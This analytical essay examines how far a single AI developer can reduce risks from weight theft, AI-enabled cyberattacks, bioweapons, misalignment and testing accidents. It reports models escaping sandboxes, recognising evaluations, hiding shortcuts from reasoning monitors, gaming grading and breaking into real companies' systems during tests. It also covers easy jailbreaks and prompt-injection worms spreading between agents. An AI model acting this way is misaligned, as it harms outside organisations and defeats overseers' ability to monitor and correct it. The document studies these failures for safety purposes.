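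| Security level | Should stop | Rough resources of such an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion |

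A company can do much of this alone. It can keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer employees access to them, watch for insider threats and hire outside experts to attempt a break-in. Level 5 is harder to reach alone, because intelligence agencies know things about foreign hackers that they don't share with private firms, and they can vet staff more deeply than an employer can. A company also has no way to deter a foreign state from trying again. Developers therefore have a good case for needing government help at this level. But they also have a commercial reason to stop short of it, because isolating networks from the outside world slows research, and a rival that doesn't do so moves faster. A developer that cites the need for government help should be able to show that it has already done what it can alone.

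How much one company's security reduces the total risk depends on who else has a similar model. If only one developer has a model with a dangerous ability, a thief can steal it only from that developer. If three developers have one, a state can steal from whichever is least secure, so better security at the other two does little to reduce the risk. A state whose own companies are only months behind gains just those months from a theft, plus whatever it would have spent on catching up. A criminal group or a poorer state gains much more, because it could not have trained such a model at all.

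### Cyberattacks

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell Claude Mythos Preview widely. The model was better at exploiting software flaws than any model on sale. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could repair their software first. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes this as *differential access*. Repairs made this way still protect software after attackers have an equally good model and a refusal no longer matters.

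Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and separates an attacker's first step, finding a weakness, from the second, building an *exploit*, which is a working method for taking advantage of the weakness. The evidence for a jump is strong for exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of that trend.

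The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Glasswing seems to have contributed to this rise, but the programme also paid for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, heavily audited software that several AI scanners had already checked, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. By contrast, the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

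If older models could have found most of the flaws, the restriction deserves less credit, because Anthropic could have paid defenders to look for the flaws without withholding its newer model. The restriction still kept the model best at writing exploits away from attackers while defenders fixed them. Epoch AI also thinks the model's lower rate of false alarms may have saved defenders a lot of checking.

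The length of the head start is also uncertain. A constant lag of six to seven months behind closed models would put open-weight models at Mythos Preview's level in October or November 2026. But Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend. If open-weight models instead stay six to seven months behind the old trend, they would reach that level in May or June 2027. Neither date is a forecast, and AISI cautions that its measurements can't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump.

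A developer that publishes its model's weights can't restrict access afterwards, so it has to change the model before release. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by filtering cyberattack material out of the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filter removed about a sixth of the 57.5-percentage-point gain the new model would otherwise have made.

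Moonshot reduced the risk compared with publishing the unfiltered model, and it did so alone, even though filtering made its own product somewhat worse. But the release still gave every attacker a far better tool than Moonshot had offered before, which would not have happened if it had published nothing. The small size of the cut also suggests a limit to filtering in this field, because writing an exploit draws on much the same skills as ordinary programming, and no developer wants to remove those. Maier (2026) noted in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check the figures until the weights came out.

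In August, Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's public release by about two weeks to run more security checks, and it planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions at first to selected partners and verified users, KrASIA reported. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's announcement that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, beating Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI had already judged CyberGym close to saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the strongest models, so Barry's estimate of six to seven months is the better guide.

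Even with that lag, GLM-5.3 is useful to attackers. In an October experiment listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before the fixes had reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Publishing a fix is therefore risky, because attackers can use it to find the flaw. Glasswing's benefits depend on how fast users install updates as well as on how many flaws the partners find.

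Many attackers don't need frontier models. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attackers were taking automated tools that security teams had built to test their own defences and running them on "cheap, capable open models" or on models accessed through illegal resellers. The NCSC found that the weaknesses these attackers exploited were not new, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The tools were faster and more persistent than human attackers, but noisy and so easy to detect.

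Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described attackers using older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome, if necessary by starting a new session and trying again (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a flaw.

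Price gives attackers another reason to use rivals' models. A long simulated attack cost AISI's researchers about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At list prices, the same attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with easy targets has good reason to start with the cheaper model, in which case refusals by Anthropic's or OpenAI's models would have no effect. The NCSC's findings show that switching from a guarded model is easy, but they don't directly measure how often it happens, because they can't show how many attackers tried a guarded model first.

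Resellers sell access to models that developers still control, so a developer that monitors its accounts well can find and close the ones resellers use, whatever its rivals do. Some of the resellers' customers will switch to open models, but those who were paying for a better model will lose access to it.

One leading developer's refusals now do very little to reduce routine cyberattacks on neglected systems. For attacks that need the newest skill at writing exploits, a leader can hold the risk down for some months, which helps most if defenders use that time to fix vulnerabilities. Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. That is a reason to want good open models, but the leading developer still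 can't control who uses them.

### Biological weapons

Far fewer people want to release a pathogen than want to steal money online, but one successful release could do far more harm. Someone also has to do the laboratory work, which makes it harder to tell how much a model's advice helps.

The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. Some could use AI models, while the others had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), so the trial found no sign that AI helped novices complete them.

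The study can't rule out a moderate effect. So few people finished that even a doubling of the success rate could easily have gone unnoticed. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. On growing cells, for instance, 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a reduction in success and a worrying increase.

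The trial also tested novices, and a trained biologist might get more out of the same advice, or might not need it. Most importantly, it tested models from mid-2025. With a lag of two to ten months, open-weight models had probably matched the general ability of those models by mid-2026. The trial therefore offers some reassurance about the models anyone can now download, but hardly any about what the newest closed models could do without their safeguards.

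How much one developer's safeguards can achieve depends on whether open-weight models offer the same help as the newest closed models. If only the closed models can give an attacker serious help, an attacker refused by one leading developer can turn only to another. Most leading developers' policies cover biological weapons, so each one's safeguards do a lot to prevent misuse. If an open-weight model already gives the same help, a closed developer's refusals mainly stop people who don't know about that model or can't run it.

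Even a delay of a few months can be valuable when the potential harm is severe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unrestricted help from AI would add a 1% chance each year of a pandemic that kills a million people. Withholding that help for six months would prevent 5,000 expected deaths, even if nobody used the time to prepare defenses. Preparing defenses in time is harder than in cybersecurity. A software company can often fix a flaw in days or weeks, but developing a vaccine or passing a law that makes DNA suppliers screen their orders usually takes much longer than the developer's lead lasts.

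Filtering may work better for biological weapons than it did for Moonshot. A model can write good code without detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, so an open-weight developer would give up less by removing that knowledge. This matters because the first developer to publish weights that can give serious help with a biological weapon ends every other developer's lead. Until then, one company can keep the ability out of free circulation by filtering it out or keeping the model closed. Once the weights are public, neither that company nor its rivals can withdraw them.

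## Misalignment: what a developer controls in its own models and what it cannot control in others'

Misalignment looks like the severe risk that a company can do most about alone. The developer of a misaligned model chose the training that produced the fault, the tests that missed it and many of the systems the model could reach. If one model refuses a user's request, the user can turn to another, but such substitution hardly matters for misalignment because a misaligned model can't move to another developer.

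A company has the most control over the models it uses itself. Its staff can try a new model before any customer has it, and they may let it write the company's code or help train its successor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models as unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company. The internal precautions it describes include software that reviews what models have done, checks on proposed code changes, classifiers that block some actions, and *sandboxes* (closed-off environments that limit what a model can reach). Anthropic can tighten all of these on its own.

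Anthropic argues that the risk is low because its models probably lack the skill to do serious harm unnoticed, and it expects little harm from the faults it knows about. It also considers a severe hidden fault that affects a model's behaviour everywhere "very unlikely". If such a fault existed, though, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends mostly on the models being too weak to do much harm or well behaved to begin with, and the company has to establish both by testing.

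### What training and testing achieved in 2026

Training can change a model's measured behaviour a great deal within months, without any action by rivals or governments. Anthropic put several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, did so in 39% of scenarios, and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 also had a low rate, at 3.3%.

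Anthropic weakened the sandbox on purpose, so the 3.1% does not estimate how often the model breaks out in ordinary use. Not every kind of behaviour improved with each release. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more willing to assert things it knew to be false when instructed to. A developer can also know about a fault without being able to remove it. After Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests in the summer, Anthropic blamed poor security and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had already described both faults when it released earlier models.

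The newer models may have done better in the sandbox because they learned to stay inside it, or because they learned to recognise the test. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic concedes that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. Britain's AISI tested a pre-release version, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

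Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of an AISI hacking test, and both Anthropic and AISI found it the most aggressive model tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

A hypothetical example shows why the 96% matters. Suppose a model suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 test runs, behaves perfectly in those, and misbehaves in half of the other 40. The developer sees misbehavior in 20 runs and records a rate of 2%, although the rate when the model doesn't suspect a test is 50%. AISI's figure doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, because a model can suspect a test and still do exactly what it would have done anyway. But the developer can't tell from an ordinary test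 which kind of model it has, so it still controls the training but knows less about how well the training worked.

Other evidence can make up for some of this. OpenAI, whose newer models can also often tell when they are being tested, monitors models during training and internal use and runs auditing agents that look for misbehaviour (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). Much of this monitoring depends on the reasoning that models write out before they act, which another model can read for signs of misbehaviour.

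A developer can accidentally make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model looked better after the penalty, but someone relying on its written reasoning would have missed more than a third of its shortcuts. A developer controls what it rewards and penalises, but has much less control over what the model learns from that. Google gives this episode as a reason for not penalising what models write in their reasoning.

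Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses similar disclosures by Anthropic, including that it exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure, trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and ran unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic could have prevented all of these. AISI's tests suggest that monitoring is getting harder even without such mistakes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

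METR, a research group that tests AI models and checks developers' claims about them, examined Anthropic's argument as a whole. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

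The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

METR had also relied partly on the model's limited capabilities in 2025, when it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was low. That reason stops holding as models improve. Anthropic called the overall risk "very low" for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with the November rating, though he thinks Anthropic's judgements about whether a new model crosses a threshold are in the end "a function of vibes".

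A developer can also limit its models' capability by declining to build a stronger one. But that precaution puts it at a greater disadvantage to its rivals than better tests or monitoring would.

### What one company's care leaves untouched

Anthropic's lower sandbox rate did not directly change models at Google, OpenAI or Moonshot, because each developer trains its own models and can produce the same kind of fault. For example, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its own grading in rare cases during training, although it did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage. Customers can avoid other models' faults in their own work by choosing a safer model, but they are still exposed, like everyone else, to a catastrophe caused by another model.

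Even a careful company may also lack an adequate method. AISI's December article states that "alignment is not solved", and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. Another week of testing will reduce the risk if a developer has skipped a test that works, but it won't help much if the best available test can't distinguish a well-behaved model from one that recognises the test. Anthropic faced a mixture of these two problems with Mythos Preview. It found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and judged them tolerable at that level of capability but not for stronger models.

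Competition makes both problems worse, because a rival can release something better while a company is still testing. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks after the 5.1 generation. METR published its verdict on the July risk on 20 October, and less than three weeks later Anthropic had a more capable model on sale. An outside check that depends on models having limited capabilities is of little use if it comes out just before a more capable model.

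Anthropic was also developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower growth in capabilities, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). None of this proves that Anthropic cut a particular test short, but testing has to speed up to keep pace with development. Staff can run automated tests overnight, but they can't speed up the work of observing how a model behaves over months of real use.

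### Safety research as a shared good

A developer can influence rivals' models by publishing its training methods, because a published method is a public good. If five developers carry equal and small risks, a method that halves a developer's risk reduces total risk about five times as much when all five use it as when only its inventor does. Publishing such methods may be the most a single company can do to reduce misalignment risk.

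It depends on adoption, however, and even a simple lesson can be hard to apply. A developer needs no new equipment to stop penalising a model's written reasoning, but a company with customers to impress may be tempted to keep the penalty because it is an easy way to make the reasoning look clean. The Google episode was an accident, so even a willing developer has to check that no penalty reaches the reasoning through some other part of a complicated training process. More ambitious methods require more resources to adopt, and rivals have to test them again on models with different training.

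Publishing mistakes, like publishing methods, helps other developers. Google bore the embarrassment of describing its faulty run, but every other developer can learn from the description. Such disclosure is a public good, so a company that considers only its own interests would disclose too little.

Some of the most useful evidence could also help rivals move faster. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for a study of how much AI speeds up the company's research, then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That fear is reasonable, but a company protecting a commercial secret would give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell which motive matters more without seeing the evidence.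 Developers can avoid part of the problem by publishing safety methods and failures separately from details of how they make models more capable, but this is sometimes hard to do.

### Does the first system decide, or the least careful developer?

People who agree on all this evidence can still disagree about how much one company's alignment work matters. Some expect the first very powerful AI system to determine the outcome, because an aligned one can help prevent disasters from later systems, while a misaligned one would leave no chance to try again. On this view, it matters enormously how careful the first developer is. Others expect many developers to build such systems, any one of which could cause a catastrophe. In that case, one company's excellent work doesn't make the other companies' systems safer, and the least careful developer accounts for most of the danger.

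Anthropic came close to the first view when it said that "you can't do safety from second place". The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included that remark in a list of complaints about the company in October, and Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Amodei's reply, in which he defends staying at the frontier on different grounds, arguing that the "race to the top" is "hugely more effective" if the careful company is there. His argument could hold even if no single system ever decides anything, but it requires rivals to follow the careful company's example.

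A small model can put the two views on one scale. Suppose developers A and B each build one very powerful system. Let $m_1$ be the chance that the first system is misaligned and causes a catastrophe, $m_2$ the same chance for the second if nothing stops it, and $d$ the chance that an aligned first system protects the world from the second. The total risk is

$$R = m_1 + (1 - m_1)(1 - d)\,m_2.$$

If $d$ is 100%, the outcome depends only on the first system, and if $d$ is zero, a failure of either system is enough to cause harm. In an invented example, A's risk is 2% if it is careful and 10% if it hurries, and B's is 30%.

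| Chance that an aligned first system protects against the second | A first and careful | A first but hurried | B first, A careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 23.5% | 30.7% |
| 0% | 31.4% | 37.0% | 31.4% |

If A is going to be first anyway, its care lowers the total risk by 8 percentage points in the top row and by 5.6 in the bottom row. The two sides therefore disagree less than it seems, because A's care reduces the risk substantially in both cases. In the bottom row, most of the risk remains even when A is careful, so B has to become careful too.

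The rows differ much more in whether A should try to be first. In the top row, the risk is 2% if A gets there first and 30% if B does. In the bottom row, the order makes no difference. Hurrying to overtake B lowers the risk in the first two rows and raises it in the last. With these numbers, hurrying lowers the risk whenever $d$ is above about 22%, but if B's risk is 12% instead of 30%, $d$ has to be above about 78%. A company that wants to justify racing on safety grounds has to be *much* safer than its rival, even after hurrying.

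The developer also has to know that it is safer. METR's review found Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, which counts against such confidence. A company that believes its risk is 2% when it is 30% would gain no safety by winning the race.

The first-system view also depends on a large lead, and the best developers are often only weeks or months apart. AI could widen the gap by speeding up the leader's research. METR estimated that it was already speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as three. But at 1.9 times the normal pace, a three-month lead is worth less than six months of ordinary progress, and rivals also use AI in their research. Speedups of this size wouldn't produce a decisive lead on their own, although much faster self-improvement could.

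Even a large lead would not automatically protect anyone. An aligned system might repair vulnerable software or discover alignment methods that other developers adopt. But to stop a rival that refused to adopt those methods, the leading developer would need a government's help or the power to coerce the rival, and that power would itself be dangerous.

A failure at a developer well behind the frontier is unlikely to be large enough to cause a catastrophe, although the opposite view assumes that any developer's failure would be. The developer's misaligned system would meet defenders who had stronger systems and some experience with the same faults, which amounts to a higher $d$ even though no single company is in charge. The greatest danger comes from a careless developer close to the frontier, so the most careless company does not necessarily pose the most risk. Defenders with stronger models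 can still lose if a single release of a pathogen is enough to cause a catastrophe, because their models may help too late.

Both views also depend on how hard alignment is. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic looks good if the problems are difficult but within reach of its approach, and that things look "rather grim for everyone" if the problems are well beyond that reach. In the model, A's risk is low and B's is high in the first case, so A's care matters. If alignment turns out to be easy, B's risk is also low and A's extra care adds little. If current methods fail at this level of capability, both risks are high, and applying those methods carefully doesn't make A much safer than B. A would then need a better method, and B would have to adopt it before building its own system.

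## Accidents: failures inside one product and failures between many

A developer can do more alone to prevent accidents in its own product than to reduce almost any other risk, because competing products rarely undo the fix. Accidents are harder to prevent when several developers rely on the same supplier, and harder still when *agents*, models that carry out tasks by themselves, act on messages from other companies' agents.

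### Harm that grows with the number of users

After launching GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had not always behaved as intended in sensitive situations, and said long conversations were one of the weak points. That October it updated the default model, training it to recognise distress, calm the conversation and direct people to professional help. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing sample answers and rating replies.

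OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that replies falling short of the company's guidelines became 65–80% less common, depending on the type of problem. Clinicians rated replies in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found 52% fewer bad replies from the newer model than from GPT-4o. These figures measure replies, so they don't show how many people came to less harm. OpenAI also wrote the guidelines, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

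OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a product has $n$ users, a share $q$ of them are at risk, and the model fails a share $f$ of those at risk, then $nqf$ people get a bad reply. Suppose developer A has 100 million weekly users and developer B has 10 million, 0.15% of each developer's users are at risk, and both models fail 10% of those people. Each week, 15,000 people get a bad reply from A's model and 1,500 from B's. If A cuts its failures by 65%, it prevents 9,750 bad replies a week, or 59% of the total, even if B does nothing. The same cut at B would prevent 975.

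Some of the benefit could still be lost, because users who miss a more affectionate chatbot may move to a rival that still offers one. OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in another 0.15% of weekly users, though the groups overlap. A company that expects to lose users has a reason not to make its chatbot less affectionate. But it also has a reason to make the change, because the people harmed are its own customers and can sue it. A court has grouped a number of mental health cases over ChatGPT into one California proceeding, and OpenAI expected more cases.

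OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further update in May for cases where signs of danger build up gradually. The update improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm.

### Hacking tests that reached real companies

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack, and they usually switch off its safeguards so that refusals don't hide what it can do. If the test environment isn't fully isolated, a model without safeguards can reach real companies' systems. This happened to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2026.

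The most extensive intrusion came from OpenAI's tests in July. Its agents were not supposed to have internet access or contact with one another. They found previously unknown flaws in a service for installing software, left each other messages there and used it to get online. Agents that were stuck on their tasks then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

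Many of the causes were under OpenAI's control. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how training had reinforced increasingly complex cheating. The test also included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring of agents' written reasoning on these tests, and it thinks the current version of that monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In late May, one team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious this was.

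OpenAI has since isolated its test environments more strictly, and it now requires this monitoring for its stronger models' training runs and tests that use tools. It is also training models to stop when a task is impossible. It paused some training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

Anthropic's four cases had a simpler cause. An outside firm had built the tests, and the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The harm varied:

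- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real.
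- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic now requires outside testers to meet set conditions before they run unreleased models without these safeguards. It has also better isolated its test environments and added monitors that can block an action as it happens.

The firm was Irregular, which tests models for several developers. Irregular also ran the tests in which Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 entered one company's systems and, in May, Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems. Gemini reportedly retrieved no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Meta promised a full retrospective, according to Fortune (2026).

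Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem mainly to one test scenario, whose invented company name matched a real web domain. The firm disabled the scenario, reviewed its logs and expanded its manual checks of what models do during tests.

### Which causes each developer could have removed

| Cause | Where it arose | Who could have removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access left on by mistake | Irregular's tests | Irregular, or any customer that checked the connection |
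| Invented target with a real company's name | Irregular's tests | Irregular |
| Unknown flaws in the software service | OpenAI's own tests | The software's maker, though OpenAI could have limited the damage |
| Monitoring that did not cover the tests | OpenAI's own tests | OpenAI |
| Models that kept attacking | OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | Each developer, in part, through training |

The companies disagree about how much to blame the models. Irregular argues that the incident reveals little about any particular model, because the real domain was poorly secured and most frontier models could have broken in. Anthropic at first described its cases as closer to operational failures, but after a longer investigation it concluded that Claude had dismissed strong evidence that the systems were real.

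The models' subsequent behaviour supports Anthropic's later view. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running list of such incidents, quotes Google's account that Gemini ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. Opus 4.7 recognised a real company but continued the attack. The open connection alone therefore did not determine how much harm followed. But a model that stops once may not stop reliably. When Anthropic reran its research model's case from various points, the model kept attacking on most runs. Newer Claude models attacked less often in a replica of the Mythos 5 test, but still attacked about 30% of the time.

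Each developer could have prevented most of its own cases without an agreement with rivals. Anthropic believes that properly isolating the tests would have prevented all four of its cases. Checking the connection would have taken very little effort, and OpenAI already had the monitoring software it needed.

### What the repeated failures say about testing and reporting

Four developers had the same problem partly because they shared a supplier, Irregular. A specialist can build better tests than each company could alone, but one mistake then reaches every customer. Replacing Irregular would not have removed the wider problem. ComplexDiscovery points out that Irregular had no part in the Hugging Face breach or in another incident involving Moonshot's Kimi. Britain's AISI deliberately gave models internet access, and they took unsanctioned actions online in 19 of 122 attempts at its hacking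 challenges.

Better isolation can also make tests less realistic. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. It usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, which leaves little time for checking. A developer that allows more time delays its own release, and its competitors would face a similar delay under a common minimum standard.

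Failures this rare are hard for one company to find. Irregular estimates that they occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in a run. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000, a developer that ran 10,000 simulations and checked them all would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. Four developers that each did this and shared their findings would have a 98% chance. Even a thorough search can miss cases. Anthropic found three incidents in about 141,000 runs, then found a fourth in runs it had overlooked.

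One company's disclosure can also prompt others to look for similar failures. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. According to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026), Irregular then worked with a customer on the fault and told all four developers in late July. If Anthropic had noticed its January case at the time and told Irregular, Irregular might have fixed its tests before Google's case in May. Such a report would have helped Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic itself.

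Google did not disclose its cases until September, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had learned of them at the end of July but felt that they did not require public disclosure. It reasoned that Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped by itself. The delay probably did little harm to Irregular's other customers, because they already knew. But an intrusion that happens to end harmlessly can expose the same fault as one that ends with deleted records, so the delay kept useful evidence from outside researchers and from developers that use other testing firms.

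Public records are a poor substitute for developers' own reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incident monitor with two entries on Meta's case. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) states that the model altered another company's internal systems. The monitor labels both summaries as AI-generated. Anyone using such records to count incidents could count one event twice and still not know whether it did any harm. In August, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal disclosure obligations and standards for testing and containment.

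### Failures between several developers' agents

All the agents in the Hugging Face breach belonged to OpenAI, so OpenAI could have studied how they affected one another. Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI found that one agent hesitated because its planned action seemed unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the message board. If tested alone, that agent might have looked safe.

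Agents from different companies can influence one another in the same way. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, argues that personal agents exchanging email and shared documents would create the conditions for a *worm*, a malicious program that spreads from one machine to the next. An instruction hidden in a message could take over one agent, which would pass the instruction on to others.

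Harm can also arise without an attacker or a disobedient agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *miscoordination*, where agents with the same goal fail to work together, *conflict* between agents with different goals, and *collusion*, where agents cooperate when they should compete, for instance by fixing prices. The paper also warns that errors which are acceptable in one system can compound across a network.

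Suppose a hundred hospitals use AI agents to order a drug from a wholesaler that can ship 1,200 boxes a week. Each hospital orders 10 boxes a week.

1. A delivery to one hospital arrives late. Its agent, which runs on developer A's model, doubles the next order and tells the wholesaler that it is worried about a shortage.
2. The wholesaler's agent, on developer B's model, tells the other hospitals that a customer expects a shortage.
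3. Their agents, on developer C's model, double their orders as a precaution.
4. The wholesaler now has orders for 2,000 boxes. It fills them as they arrive, so 60 hospitals get 20 boxes each and 40 get none.

The wholesaler's supply never changed. The agents' messages were all honest, and each agent did what a careful human buyer might have done. If one hospital doubles its order, the total rises only to 1,010 boxes. A shortage begins only when more than 20 hospitals double their orders.

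Developer C would probably miss this in testing. A test with one hospital, or even 20, would show sensible behaviour and no shortage. C could simulate a hundred hospitals, but it would also need to know how B's agent phrases warnings, what instructions the wholesaler gave that agent and how much stock there is. Even then, B could change its model the day after the test, which could make the results out of date.

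The number of combinations also grows quickly. If ten developers each offer three models, there are 405 ways to pair models from different developers and 3,240 ways to combine three. These figures leave out differences in customers' instructions, the tools each agent can use and how many copies are running. Hammond and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers built and tested AI systems in isolation, and called for tests with many agents and for more open-ended simulations.

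A developer can still reduce these risks alone. It can test its agents against copies of themselves and against rivals' public models. It can also train them to distrust unauthorised instructions, as OpenAI is doing. That distrust would help against Green's worm but not against the drug shortage, where nobody gave an improper instruction. An agent that ignored every supplier's warning would also miss real shortages. B could break the chain by having its agent check stock before passing on a warning, but it has no particular reason to examine that step until someone has identified the chain.

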